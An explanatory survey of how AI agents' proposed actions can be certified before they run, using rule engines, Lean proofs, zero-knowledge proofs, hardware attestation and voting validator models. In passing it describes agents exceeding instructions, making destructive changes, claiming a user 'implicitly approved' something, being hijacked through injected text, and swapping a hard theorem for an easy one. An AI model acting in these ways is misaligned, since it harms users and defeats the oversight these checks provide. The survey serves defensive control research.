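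More powerful memory can make a policy harder to analyse in advance. If the policy's counters only go up, as in a spending cap, software can still do the analysis. Ray shows that once a policy uses two counters that can also go down, no general method can decide even whether the policy is trivial. Checking a single payment remains easy, but the company may be unable to work out what its rules allow overall.

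A provenance graph records where values came from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds one by recording the source of every argument in every tool call and linking the calls by those sources. A certifier can use the graph to check whether the agent took an account number from the supplier file or from an email. *Soteria* gives its plan verifier similar information in symbolic form: a step counter, a log of every call and a map of which outputs contributed to each value. The verifier can then check that approval comes before payment by comparing their step numbers.

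A ledger can combine several of these records. *TraceGrant* (2026) requires each proposed effect to match an open obligation in the task, evidence for its important arguments, and the remaining execution budget. Under such a scheme, a second payment of the same invoice would match no open obligation. If the ledger also records policy versions, as Liu Yanglet and colleagues recommend, an auditor can check separately whether a payment obeyed the rules in force when it was made and whether the current rules would permit it. The ledger may hold private documents and customer data, so the company has to restrict who can read it.

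### Which history must survive

Keeping a full history takes a lot of resources, so a designer may prefer to store only the current state and a list of everything the agent might propose in that state. *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) proves that this shortcut can make certification impossible even when the list is complete. The paper's "harness" is the software between a model and its tools. It receives a proposed action and responds, for example by running, changing, delaying or stopping it.

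The smallest example has two safe states, 0 and 1, one failed state, and two possible proposals, *left* and *right*. In state 0, *left* is harmless and *right* causes failure. In state 1, the effects are reversed. The agent also has a history, L or R, that never changes. With history L it proposes only *left*, and with history R only *right*. The harness has only one response and cannot refuse.

An agent with history L in state 0 is therefore safe forever, as is an agent with history R in state 1. If the harness discards the history, it has to treat both proposals as possible in both states. Each state then has a proposal that leads to failure, so the harness can certify neither state. Its list of proposals is complete, but it no longer has the connection between the agent's history and its next proposal.

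The general result says exactly when a designer can discard the history safely. Let S(x, m, a) be the set of responses that keep the system in the safe region when it is in state *x*, the history is *m* and the agent proposes *a*. Nothing is lost if and only if

⋂ₘ S(x, m, a) ≠ ∅

for every state *x* that the harness could certify for some history, and every proposal *a* that can occur there. The intersection runs over all the histories that could have led to the proposal. In words, at least one response must be safe whichever of those histories is the true one.

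Suppose the agent proposes a payment to a supplier's new account number. An employee may or may not have telephoned the supplier to confirm the number. If the certifier's record doesn't show whether this happened, the only safe response is to hold the payment. Certificate systems nearly always have this option, unlike the harness in the small example, so lost history need not make them unsafe. But it makes them reject or escalate payments they could have certified, which lowers their executable yield, the share of the agent's proposals that they certify.

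The paper's experiment had the same outcome. Zhong and Zhu ran a language model through 450 episodes under each of four arrangements, and in 428 of them the model made only proposals that the harness was built to expect. With full information, the harness completed and verified all 428. Without information about which backend system was authoritative, it broke no rules but completed none. With limited power to redirect the work, it completed 410. When it could not check the effects of its actions, 410 tasks finished, but it could not certify any of them as complete.

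The guarantee assumes that the list of possible proposals is complete, but in the other 22 episodes, about 5 per cent of the total, the model departed from the list. An attacker in control of the agent could do so at will. This also limits a more encouraging theorem in the paper, which shows that the proposal itself can sometimes make up for missing history. If the agent proposes a retry only when the first attempt has failed, the proposal reveals the failure to the harness. But a hijacked agent could propose a retry after a success, so a certifier for payments should look up the first attempt in its own records.

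Agents often condense a long job into a few paragraphs to save space, which can also lose history. Under Zhong and Zhu's criterion, a language model's summary is good enough only if it preserves every distinction that affects future proposals, permissions, observations and safe responses. A summary that says "The supplier's new account has been confirmed" without giving the account number fails this test, because the agent could then propose a payment to a different new account.

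When information is missing, working out the safe responses in advance can also take a lot of computation. If the system could be in any of N hidden situations, an exact analysis may have to consider every non-empty set of them. There are 2ᴺ − 1 such sets, or more than a million for N = 20. A certifier that directly records approvals, totals and account numbers avoids much of this work because it has less to infer.

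## How can rules and proofs certify an action?

Once the certifier has a complete proposal and a reliable history, it must reach a decision and produce a certificate that other software can check. Many rules require no judgement. A program can determine whether 4,200 is less than 5,000, or whether an account number matches the one on file. For such rules, the certificate can be a signed decision by a rule engine, a formal proof, a short cryptographic proof, or a hardware-signed statement that a particular check ran. These certificates differ in what they establish and in what the executor must trust.

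### What a certificate contains

Liu Yanglet and colleagues describe a full certificate as a stack of up to nine parts, each of which is evidence for a different requirement. For the invoice of 4,200 euros, the stack might look like this:

| Part | What it covers | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent and the person or role it acts for | The invoice agent, for the accounts department |
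| Authority | Credentials limited to this action | Permission to pay this supplier |
| Source | Where the evidence came from, and whether the agent could use it | The invoice, the order and the supplier file |
| Policy | The rules that apply | The three payment rules |
| Risk | Limits and running totals | 4,200 is under 5,000, and 13,200 is under 20,000 |
| Computation | Calculations that others can repeat | 9,000 + 4,200 = 13,200 |
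| Privacy | Who may see, keep and release the data | Access to the supplier's bank details |
| Human approval | An approval, where the rules require one | None, because the account has not changed |
| Lineage | Versions of the rules and the certificate, and the time | The rules in force that day |

The policy determines which parts are compulsory. Liu Yanglet and colleagues suggest six levels of risk, the highest of which requires an outside reviewer or a regulator. They also warn of "certificate laundering", in which a weak certifier approves a high-risk action without authority. The executor therefore has to check who issued a certificate as well as whether it is valid.

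### A signed decision by a rule engine

The simplest certificate is a signed record that a program applied the rules and allowed the action. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a system of this type called the Open Agent Passport. It intercepts each tool call before it runs and computes

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

Here T is the tool call with its parameters. P is the agent's "passport", a signed list of the actions the agent may take and their limits, and Π is the set of rules for this type of action. The result D is allow, deny or escalate. L is a signed log entry that records the agent, the tool, the parameters, the decision and the time.

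The engine first denies the call if the passport is inactive or does not list this type of action, or if no rules exist for that type. It also denies the call if the agent's owner has not passed the identity checks the rules require. Then it goes through the rules, such as "amount > limit per transaction", and denies the call as soon as one holds. If the passport requires approval, the engine should answer "escalate", but the software does not implement this yet. Any call that passes all these steps may run. Rules can only compare numbers and look up values in lists, so the engine always finishes, typically after three to eight rules.

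Because these rules are reasons to refuse, the engine denies any call that lacks a required field. But if the policy writer forgot a rule, the engine allows every call that rule would have stopped.

No language model runs inside the engine, so the same inputs always lead to the same decision, and persuasive text can't change it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) explains why a language model is vulnerable to such text. The model reads its instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably marks who wrote which part. An attacker can therefore make text in a document look like an instruction. A rule engine receives the amount as a number in a field, so the wording of an email can't affect whether 7,300 is less than 5,000.

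Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the system, measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 requests, not counting the network trip between the agent and the server. Looking up the passport took about 20 milliseconds, applying the rules 15, and signing 10. In a public contest, people tried to persuade a banking agent to make forbidden transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 per cent) under permissive rules and in none of 879 under restrictive ones. The restrictive passport listed no permitted actions and had a limit of zero dollars, so the engine would have refused any transfer. The result therefore shows that the engine enforced its rules, but not how well it separates good transfers from bad ones.

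Bhattarai and Vu describe a more general version, the Command Gate. Its designer fixes a finite set A of action types, a type for every parameter, and a function σ that allows or denies each action based on its parameters and the context. The model can only propose an action from A, and a trusted adapter turns it into a real tool call if σ allows it. Their theorem states that if σ is deterministic, contains no language model and decides on every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause the gate to run an action outside A or one that σ denies.

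This follows almost directly from the assumptions, since the only route to execution goes through σ and the model's text cannot alter σ. The assumptions are hard to satisfy. The theorem also takes the context as given, so if σ looks up a supplier's account in a file that the agent can edit, an attacker can have the agent change the file without altering σ. Bhattarai and Vu limit their claim to authorisation, and point out that a user authorised to send emails can still send harmful ones.

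Anyone with the public key can confirm that the engine's owner signed a decision and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not show that the engine applied the rules correctly, because a faulty engine can sign a wrong decision. The executor therefore has to trust the engine, the signing key and the facts the engine received. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) reduces the need to trust the engine by recording every input. Since the rules are deterministic, an outsider can check the signatures on the facts, apply the rules again and compare the results. This exposes a wrong decision only after the action has run, unless the executor repeats the check itself beforehand.

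Large organisations usually have several sets of rules, from the company, the team and the user. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives exact rules for combining them. The agent may use only tools that every set permits, and when it hands work to another agent, permissions and budgets can shrink but never grow. The paper's system intervened in 94.8 per cent of events that violated the policy, and agents completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks.

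### A formal proof

Anyone who relies on a rule engine's answer must either trust it or repeat the engine's work. If the answer comes with a formal proof, they can instead check the proof with a small general-purpose program that contains nothing specific to payments or files. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) builds such certificates in Lean, a language for writing mathematics and programs. Lean's small core program, the kernel, can check each step of a proof.

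Each type of action has a precondition, which must hold before the action, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. In Koomullil's example, a user asks an agent to tidy project notes by deleting drafts more than 30 days old and merging the rest. For deleting the file *p*, with σ for the state of the file system before the deletion and σ′ for the state after it, the conditions are

Pre(σ, p) = exists(p) ∧ age(p) > 30 days ∧ owner(p) = user ∧ p is in the permitted folder

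Post(σ, σ′, p) = (σ′ is σ without p)

The agent first proposes deleting *old_meeting.md*. The file is 52 days old, belongs to the user and is in the permitted folder, so the certifier can prove all four parts of the precondition. The agent then proposes deleting *team_design.md* from a shared folder, believing it is also a draft. That file belongs to the team, so a certificate would have to contain a proof that "team" equals "user". No such proof exists, so Lean rejects the certificate and the file stays. The agent completes seven of nine deletions and then merges the remaining notes. This example is a sketch with invented numbers and no measurements.

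Koomullil's complete certificate contains proofs of the precondition and the postcondition, and a proof that running the action on the old state gives the new one. The system checks the precondition, runs the action, checks the postcondition and then issues the certificate, so only the proof of the precondition can serve as permission to act. The other proofs confirm that the action did what it should have done, which permission alone cannot show. For a sequence of actions, the certificate also requires each step to start from the state in which the previous one ended, so the agent cannot leave out a step in the middle.

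The certifier can prove conditions this simple mechanically. It makes four comparisons, as a rule engine would, and Lean records the result in a form that anyone can recheck. Anyone relying on the proof must still trust Lean's kernel, the conditions and the description of the file system. If the description gives the wrong owner for a file, Lean will accept a proof that the agent may delete it.

Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and a Lean file can define new assumptions that make a false statement provable. A checker must therefore list everything a proof depends on. Koomullil's audit accepts Lean's three standard axioms and a list of openly declared assumptions, and rejects any certificate that depends on "sorry". The certificates for sequences of actions need no axioms.

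In a small test of the method, separate from the file-deletion example, Koomullil inserted 18 actions labelled unsafe into an agent's work in a test file system. The Lean-based gate blocked 12 of them (67 per cent), short of the 95 per cent target, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Neither blocked any of 6 legitimate actions. Five of the six actions that got past the gate were deletions within a limit of five set by the rules, so allowing them was correct under the gate's policy.

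Proofs become more valuable when establishing a property takes more than a comparison, for example showing that a payment program never exceeds a limit whatever invoices it receives. Finding such proofs, including their loop invariants, was the bottleneck for Necula and Lee, but AI models can now do much of this work. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), AI agents prove that programs written in Rust meet their specifications. For one program, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 wrote a proof of about 150 lines in roughly two minutes. It found essentially the same invariant as the benchmark's proof, which it had never seen.

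As with proof-carrying code, nobody needs to trust the prover. The agent may fill in only the proof, and the system rejects any submission that changes even one byte of the theorem, because an agent could otherwise replace a hard statement with an easy one and prove that. The system also rejects axioms beyond the standard three and rechecks each accepted proof from scratch in a clean copy. Two minutes is a long time to wait for a single payment, but a company could prove a payment program correct once and use it for every invoice.

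### A succinct cryptographic proof

A Lean proof can be long, and whoever checks it can read all the data it refers to. Cryptographic proofs can be short and quick to check however large the computation behind them is, and they can keep the data secret. The usual methods work with equations between numbers, so the rule first has to be written in that form.

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) translates logic into polynomials, which are expressions made by adding and multiplying numbers and variables. A rule's polynomial equals zero if the rule holds and is positive if the rule is broken.

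| Rule | Polynomial | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| s = t | (s − t)² | The two values are equal |
| A and B | A + B | Both parts are zero |
| A or B | A × B | At least one part is zero |
| A holds in every row of a table | The sum of A over all rows | A is zero in each row |

Squaring the differences stops errors from cancelling. If one account number is too high by 3 and another too low by 3, the plain differences add up to zero, but their squares add up to 18. Since no part can be negative, a sum is zero only if every part is zero. Gabbay uses this to prove that the polynomial is zero exactly when the original rule holds.

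Take the rule that a payment must go to the supplier's registered account unless a person has approved another one. Let *a* be the account in the proposal and *r* the registered account, and let *f* be 1 if there is an approval and 0 if not. The rule "a = r or f = 1" becomes

(a − r)² × (f − 1)²

Suppose the registered account is 4071, with the number shortened for convenience. A payment to 4071 without an approval gives

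(4071 − 4071)² × (0 − 1)² = 0 × 1 = 0

so it is valid. A payment to account 4074 without an approval gives

(4074 − 4071)² × (0 − 1)² = 9 × 1 = 9

so it is invalid. If an employee approves the new account, *f* becomes 1, the second factor becomes zero, and the payment is valid again.

A limit can be added as a range check, which Gabbay gives the value 0 if the number is within the range and 1 if it is not. With the limit of 5,000 euros, the invoice for 7,300 euros is invalid even if it names the right account, because the two checks add up to 0 + 1 = 1.

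To cover a longer computation, the prover puts the steps in a table with pointers between them. Gabbay's example calculates 2² = 4. Each column holds a base, an exponent, a result and a pointer to the column for the next smaller exponent. A table with only the final column fails the check, although its result is correct, because the steps it points to are missing. A supplier's daily total could work the same way, with each entry adding one payment to the previous total.

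The resulting certificate has six fields:

Cert = (policyID, action, pub, vk, paramsHash, π)

They identify the rule and the version of the compiler that translated it, the proposed action, the public data needed to check it, the approved verification key, the settings of the proof system, and the proof π itself. The proof establishes that

there is some private data *w* for which R(pub, w) = 0

where R is the polynomial relation for this rule and this action.

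The certificate shows only that there is some private data that satisfies the rule. If the approval flag *f* were part of that data and nothing else constrained it, an agent could always set *f* to 1 and get a valid certificate for a fraudulent account. To prevent this, the designer has to make the flag public or add a condition that links it to an employee's signature.

The proof can be short because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so testing them at one point chosen at random from an enormous range almost certainly exposes a difference. The prover first commits to its data, which fixes them without revealing them, and then answers a challenge at a random point. In practice, the challenge is computed by hashing the data committed so far, so the prover and verifier need no back-and-forth. A cheating prover still has a chance of success, but the designer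 can make it negligibly small. Gabbay's paper covers only the mathematics and leaves a tested compiler and measurements of proving time to later work.

### Certificates for private traces

Certification can conflict with privacy. Liu Yanglet and colleagues point out that a certifier needs evidence about the trace, which may contain customer records, confidential prompts or the data that the policy is meant to protect. A zero-knowledge proof resolves this by convincing the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could prove that it made no more than five queries to a database without showing the queries, or that it used only approved sources without showing the documents.

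Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a working version for orders in financial markets. One agent has to convince another that a client's order does not exceed 10 million dollars, without disclosing the amount. It hides the amount *v* in a commitment

C = vG + bH

where G and H are fixed public elements of a mathematical group and *b* is a secret random number. The random number conceals *v*, and the agent cannot later claim that C contained a different amount unless it can solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

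The verifier can subtract commitments of this type without opening them, so it calculates limit · G − C, a commitment to the unused part of the limit, limit − v. The agent then proves that both hidden numbers, v and limit − v, lie between 0 and 2³² − 1 cents. For an order of 7.35 million dollars, the unused part is 2.65 million, and the proof succeeds. For an order of 12.5 million, it would be minus 2.5 million, which is outside the range, so the agent cannot produce a valid proof.

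The proof also includes the order's reference, the version of the rule, the identities of both agents and a number that the verifier issues for this request only. In the tests, a valid proof failed when an agent presented it for another order or under a new version of the rule.

A second prototype covers more than one number. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) defines an authorisation as valid when its proof belongs to this agent, concerns this request, applies to this context and satisfies this policy. Leaving out any of these conditions permits a different misuse. If the proof were not tied to the request, for example, an agent could obtain a proof for a small payment and present it with a large one. The prototype implements the link to the agent, a link to the agent's overall plan and a fixed policy, but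 not the link to the context.

Some designers also want to prove that a language model itself ran correctly, which takes far more computation than proving that an action passed a check. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) therefore limits the proof to comparing an agent's recorded outputs with those from a repeat run.

| What the proof covers | Time to produce | Time to check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
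| A hidden 32-bit number is within range | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | Gopalakrishna |
| The agent, its plan and the policy match | 352 ms | 309 ms | Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández |
| Recorded and repeated outputs match | 174–750 ms | 1.3 ms | *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* |
| One pass through a model with 7 billion parameters | About 120 seconds | Not given | *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* |
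| Output of a model with 13 billion parameters | About 15 minutes | Not given | Gopalakrishna |

The figures come from different machines and methods, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Those in the second row include the time to start the software on each run. This probably accounts for most of the 309 milliseconds, because checking a proof from the same system, Groth16, takes 1.3 milliseconds in the third row. The proofs in the first two rows are only 608 and 805 bytes long.

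The computation needed for a proof is no longer a serious obstacle for checks on amounts, lists and approvals. The kind of rule matters more. Gopalakrishna notes that whether a message is appropriate for a client, for example, can't be reduced to arithmetic. The prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández compiles the policy into its constraints, so changing the rules means recompiling them.

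Anyone who relies on such a certificate has to trust the cryptographic assumptions, the software that checks the proof, and the translation of the rule into equations. Groth16 also needs a one-time setup that uses secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Gopalakrishna's system needs no such setup. Even with zero-knowledge proofs, an observer can still see who requested which check and when, so a burst of checks on order limits reveals that somebody is trading.

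### Hardware attestation

A cryptographic proof about an amount applies to the number the agent committed to, which may not be the true one. An agent could commit to 7.35 million dollars and place an order for 12.5 million. Gopalakrishna regards this gap, rather than the time needed to generate a proof, as the main limitation of the approach. One remedy is to run the proving software next to the company's database, so that the agent never handles the number. Another is to have hardware confirm which program produced the number.

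The hardware feature is an enclave, a part of a computer isolated from all other software on the machine, including the operator's. When a program starts in an enclave, the platform takes a fingerprint of the program's code, called a measurement, and can sign a document containing the measurement. Someone elsewhere can compare it with the published program's measurement. If the two match and the signature is genuine, that exact program was running.

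*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses this to show that an agent's developer really ran a promised safety check. A public wrapper program contains the check and controls everything that goes into and out of the agent. The developer's agent runs inside the wrapper as a secret input, so the developer need not publish it. For each input *x* and response *r*, the enclave signs a document with the wrapper's measurement and the fingerprint

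d = Hash(x, r)

The user recalculates the fingerprint and compares the measurement. This shows that the known check ran on this input before the response came out, but not that the check was any good.

The same method would strengthen a rule engine's signature, because an attestation would also show that the published engine made the decision. Attestation can cover the engine's inputs too. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, an agent that needs a calculation, such as a drug dose, runs approved code and submits either an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof that this code produced the result. The rule engine accepts the result only if the code matches a registered, audited version.

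Attestation works for any program, including ones too large or too complicated for a cryptographic proof, and it adds little computation. But the user has to trust the maker of the hardware and the company that runs the platform. Attestation can establish facts that a mathematical proof cannot, but it is not simply a stronger kind of certificate, because a proof does not require that trust.

Gopalakrishna combines an attestation with a proof. The attestation contains a fingerprint of the commitment, the rule and the request, and the proof contains a fingerprint of the attestation. Both include the same one-time number. An attacker therefore cannot pair a genuine attestation with a proof from another request. The combination is meant to show that the order is within the limit and that an approved program read the amount.

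So far, the test has used a simulated attestation authority whose secret key anyone can derive. It shows that the protocol works from end to end, but it provides no security and no timings for real hardware. Even a real enclave would leave a gap, because the attestation identifies the program but not its input. Amazon's version of the enclave has no network connection of its own and receives all its data through the surrounding machine. It would need an encrypted connection to the database that ends inside the enclave, so that the machine could delay the data but not read or change them. Even a routine update to the program also changes its measurement, and somebody has to register the new one.

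### Proof of the wrong rule

Critics often object that all these certificates show only that an action conforms to a specification, not that the specification is right. Gabbay and Koomullil both concede this. In Koomullil's test, one of the actions that got through moved a recently changed file. The rules restricted the age of files for deletions but not for moves, so a longer proof or a better kernel would not have stopped it.

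The objection is correct, but the proof is still useful. Without a certificate, an unsafe action can result from a bad rule, a faulty check or a manipulated agent, and it may be hard to tell which. A sound proof eliminates faulty checks and much of the risk from manipulation, so the place to look is the rules, which are usually short and written down. In Koomullil's test, the missing condition was visible in the log, and adding it to the rules would protect every later run.

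A company can also prevent the agent from changing the rules. In Gopalakrishna's system, the people responsible for a rule sign it, and the verifier checks their signature each time it reads the rule. A hijacked agent therefore cannot register a $20 million limit and then prove that it complied with it.

The objection is stronger when the rule passes through several translations. An accountant can spot a mistake in "amount > limit per transaction" but cannot review the 531 arithmetic constraints in the prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, who treat a mismatch between the intended and the encoded policy as a security problem in its own right. A cryptographic certificate can therefore be harder to forge than a rule engine's signature, yet more likely to certify compliance with the wrong rule. For a company that checks its own invoices and is allowed to see all the data, a signed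 decision based on readable rules is probably the better choice. The cryptographic version is worth the extra translation when the verifier belongs to another organisation or must not see the data.

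## Can a language model or a person issue the certificate?

A company can turn "no payment above 5,000 euros" into an exact rule, but not "this change is a sensible response to the incident" or "this is what the user meant". *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to fix a database connection problem, blames the firewall, and proposes opening the database to the whole internet. The command is well formed, and the agent has permission to change firewall settings. A rule against public databases would catch this mistake, but not the one in the paper's second example, where an agent deletes a folder called "active" because it takes the name to mean backups in progress. The folder holds the only copies from which the company could restore its data.

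Catching such mistakes requires interpreting the situation, which in practice only a language model or a person can do. Both sometimes approve actions they should have stopped.

### Approval by the agent itself

As explained earlier, Liu Yanglet and colleagues rule out letting the agent that wrote a proposal check it, even though that agent already knows the situation and could do so with little extra work. Test results support them. When He and Yu had an agent summarise its proposal, list what could go wrong and then decide, it approved 18.5 per cent of the unsafe changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Their employer, OpenAI, optimises its coding agent to complete tasks, which they say creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle.

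Using a second model solves only part of the problem if that model relies on the first one's account. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a language model that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers remove the agent's explanations, because the agent could write that the user had "implicitly approved" something. They also remove the results of tool calls, where attackers can plant instructions. When they put this material back in, the classifier got worse at judging agents that exceed their instructions. Without it, however, if an agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

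By contrast, the certifying models in He and Yu's design read the agent's evidence and reasoning, since they could hardly judge whether a change fits an incident without this material. This exposes the models to any instructions hidden in it, which He and Yu list as a possible attack.

### Several models voting

Semantic Quorum Assurance requires a group of models, called validators, to vote on each change. He and Yu built it on their own framework for managing cloud systems, OpenKedge. The agent submits the exact change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a log of what it observed. The system then scores the risk from 0 to 1:

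R_base = max(B × P, γI, λD)

R = 1 − (1 − R_base)(1 − ηU)

B is the share of the infrastructure affected, and P is the level of privilege needed. I measures how irreversible the change is, D how sensitive the data are, and U how incomplete the evidence is. The operator sets the weights γ, λ and η. The formula takes the largest term rather than an average, so an irreversible deletion scores high even if the data are not sensitive. With γ = 0.8, such a deletion scores at least 0.8. If U is 0.4 and η is 0.5, the gaps in the evidence raise a score of 0.8 to 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84.

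Riskier changes need more validators (two, four or seven in the prototype) and a higher approval threshold. Each validator has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and runs without credentials or network access. It signs its vote together with fingerprints of the change and the evidence. The system gives each vote a confidence score based partly on the validator's past reliability.

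The system issues a certificate only if the approving votes, weighted by expertise and confidence, reach the threshold. The diversity rules limit how many validators may share a model family or a role, and how closely any two validators' past errors may match. Validators in some roles can also veto an action by rejecting it with enough confidence. Suppose four validators consider deleting the "active" folder, the threshold is 2.4 and the veto level is 0.8. Three approve, with weighted scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, totaling 2.5. But the backup specialist rejects the deletion with a confidence of 0.9, so the system issues no certificate. The executor checks the signatures and repeats the selection of validators, so that nobody can swap in more lenient ones.

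He and Yu tested the system on invented changes to cloud systems, which they labelled safe or unsafe themselves:

| Who checked the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A rule engine | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3 per cent corresponds to about two approvals in 600 trials. The figure rose to 6.9 per cent without the diversity rules and to 3.7 per cent without vetoes. The third row used copies of a small, fast model, so its poor result may be partly due to a weaker model and not just a lack of diversity. The certificate proves that the chosen validators voted and that their votes met the requirements, but He and Yu do not claim that certified changes are safe.

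### Models that make the same mistakes

Voting improves on a single validator only if the validators make different mistakes. Suppose three validators each wrongly approve 5 per cent of bad proposals, and two approvals are enough for a certificate. If their errors are independent, the probability that a bad proposal gets a certificate is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7 per cent. If they always err on the same proposals, it is 5 per cent, and the second and third validators add nothing.

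A simple model covers the cases in between. The validators all give the same answer on a share ρ of the bad proposals and judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two validators' errors is then ρ, and the probability of a wrong certificate is

0.05ρ + 0.00725(1 − ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three models from different companies. Each model correctly picked the better of two answers in 91 to 93 per cent of cases, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With that value, the formula gives 3.1 per cent, so the vote would prevent only about 38 per cent of one validator's wrong approvals, compared with more than 85 per cent if the errors were independent.

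Hossain and colleagues also calculate how many independent judges a group of *n* is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main group of ten judges, built from five smaller models, had a correlation of 0.21 and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were equivalent to 1.4. Mixing strong and weak models made a group more independent but not always more accurate. A group of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right in 91.5 per cent of cases, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone.

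Other studies found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of automated judge. None of these tasks involved approving actions, so the exact figures may not apply to certificates. In He and Yu's simulation, unsafe approvals rose from 0.1 per cent with uncorrelated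 errors to 8.4 per cent with fully correlated ones.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) sets a condition on how many signatures a certificate needs when validators can make the same mistake. Methods for reaching agreement among computers usually allow for some malicious participants and assume that the others apply the rules correctly. But several language models can follow the voting procedure exactly and still approve the same bad change. If at most *f* validators are malicious and at most *e* honest ones make the same mistake, a bad change can collect up to *f* + *e* signatures, so the certificate must require more than *f* + *e*.

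With seven validators, *f* = 1 and *e* = 3, a certificate must require at least five signatures. Good changes will still get five if one honest validator fails to respond. But if *e* is 4, a certificate needs six signatures, and good changes may no longer get them. A designer therefore has to measure *e* and cannot assume it is small just because the models have different names.

### Knowing when to ask

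*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models can tell what a user has permitted. Each of its 156 scenarios gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the agent proposes moving a thumbnail to the trash. A matching scenario differs only in that the agent proposes deleting the thumbnail permanently. The benchmark has 48 such pairs, which vary whether the user requested the action, whether anyone can undo it, what is at stake, and who will see the result.

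Three computer science students supplied the reference answers, and a majority agreed on 149 scenarios. The table compares ten models with that majority.

| Model | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 26.7% |
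| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The students are a small group and agreed with each other only moderately, so some of these "errors" are differences of opinion. Agreement with them is also a poor measure of judgement. Pochampally's simple keyword rule matched the students more often than eight of the models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so it mostly ignored the details that should matter. Rewording the question without changing its meaning shifted how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points.

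In a second test, the models carried out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5 per cent to 4.2 per cent. The two tests differ in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but the result suggests that an agent will not reliably stop itself where it would advise others to stop. The three models tested with explicit written rules were right in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, so a company that uses a model as certifier should write down as much of its policy as it can.

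### Classifiers that approve coding agents' actions

Coding agents already use models as approvers on a large scale. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. Auto mode uses the classifier described above, which works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length about the actions the first flags, which cuts false blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent but lets more dangerous actions through. OpenAI's Auto-review is a separate agent that checks actions its coding agent, Codex, would take outside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer.

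| System | Dangerous actions | Wrongly approved | Harmless actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of agents exceeding instructions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of agents exceeding instructions | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of hijacked agents | 0.7% | 0.9% |

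The false-block figures come from the companies' own internal use. OpenAI's figure is the share of actions that Auto-review refused although users had approved them. The 17 per cent represents about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a set of code changes, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

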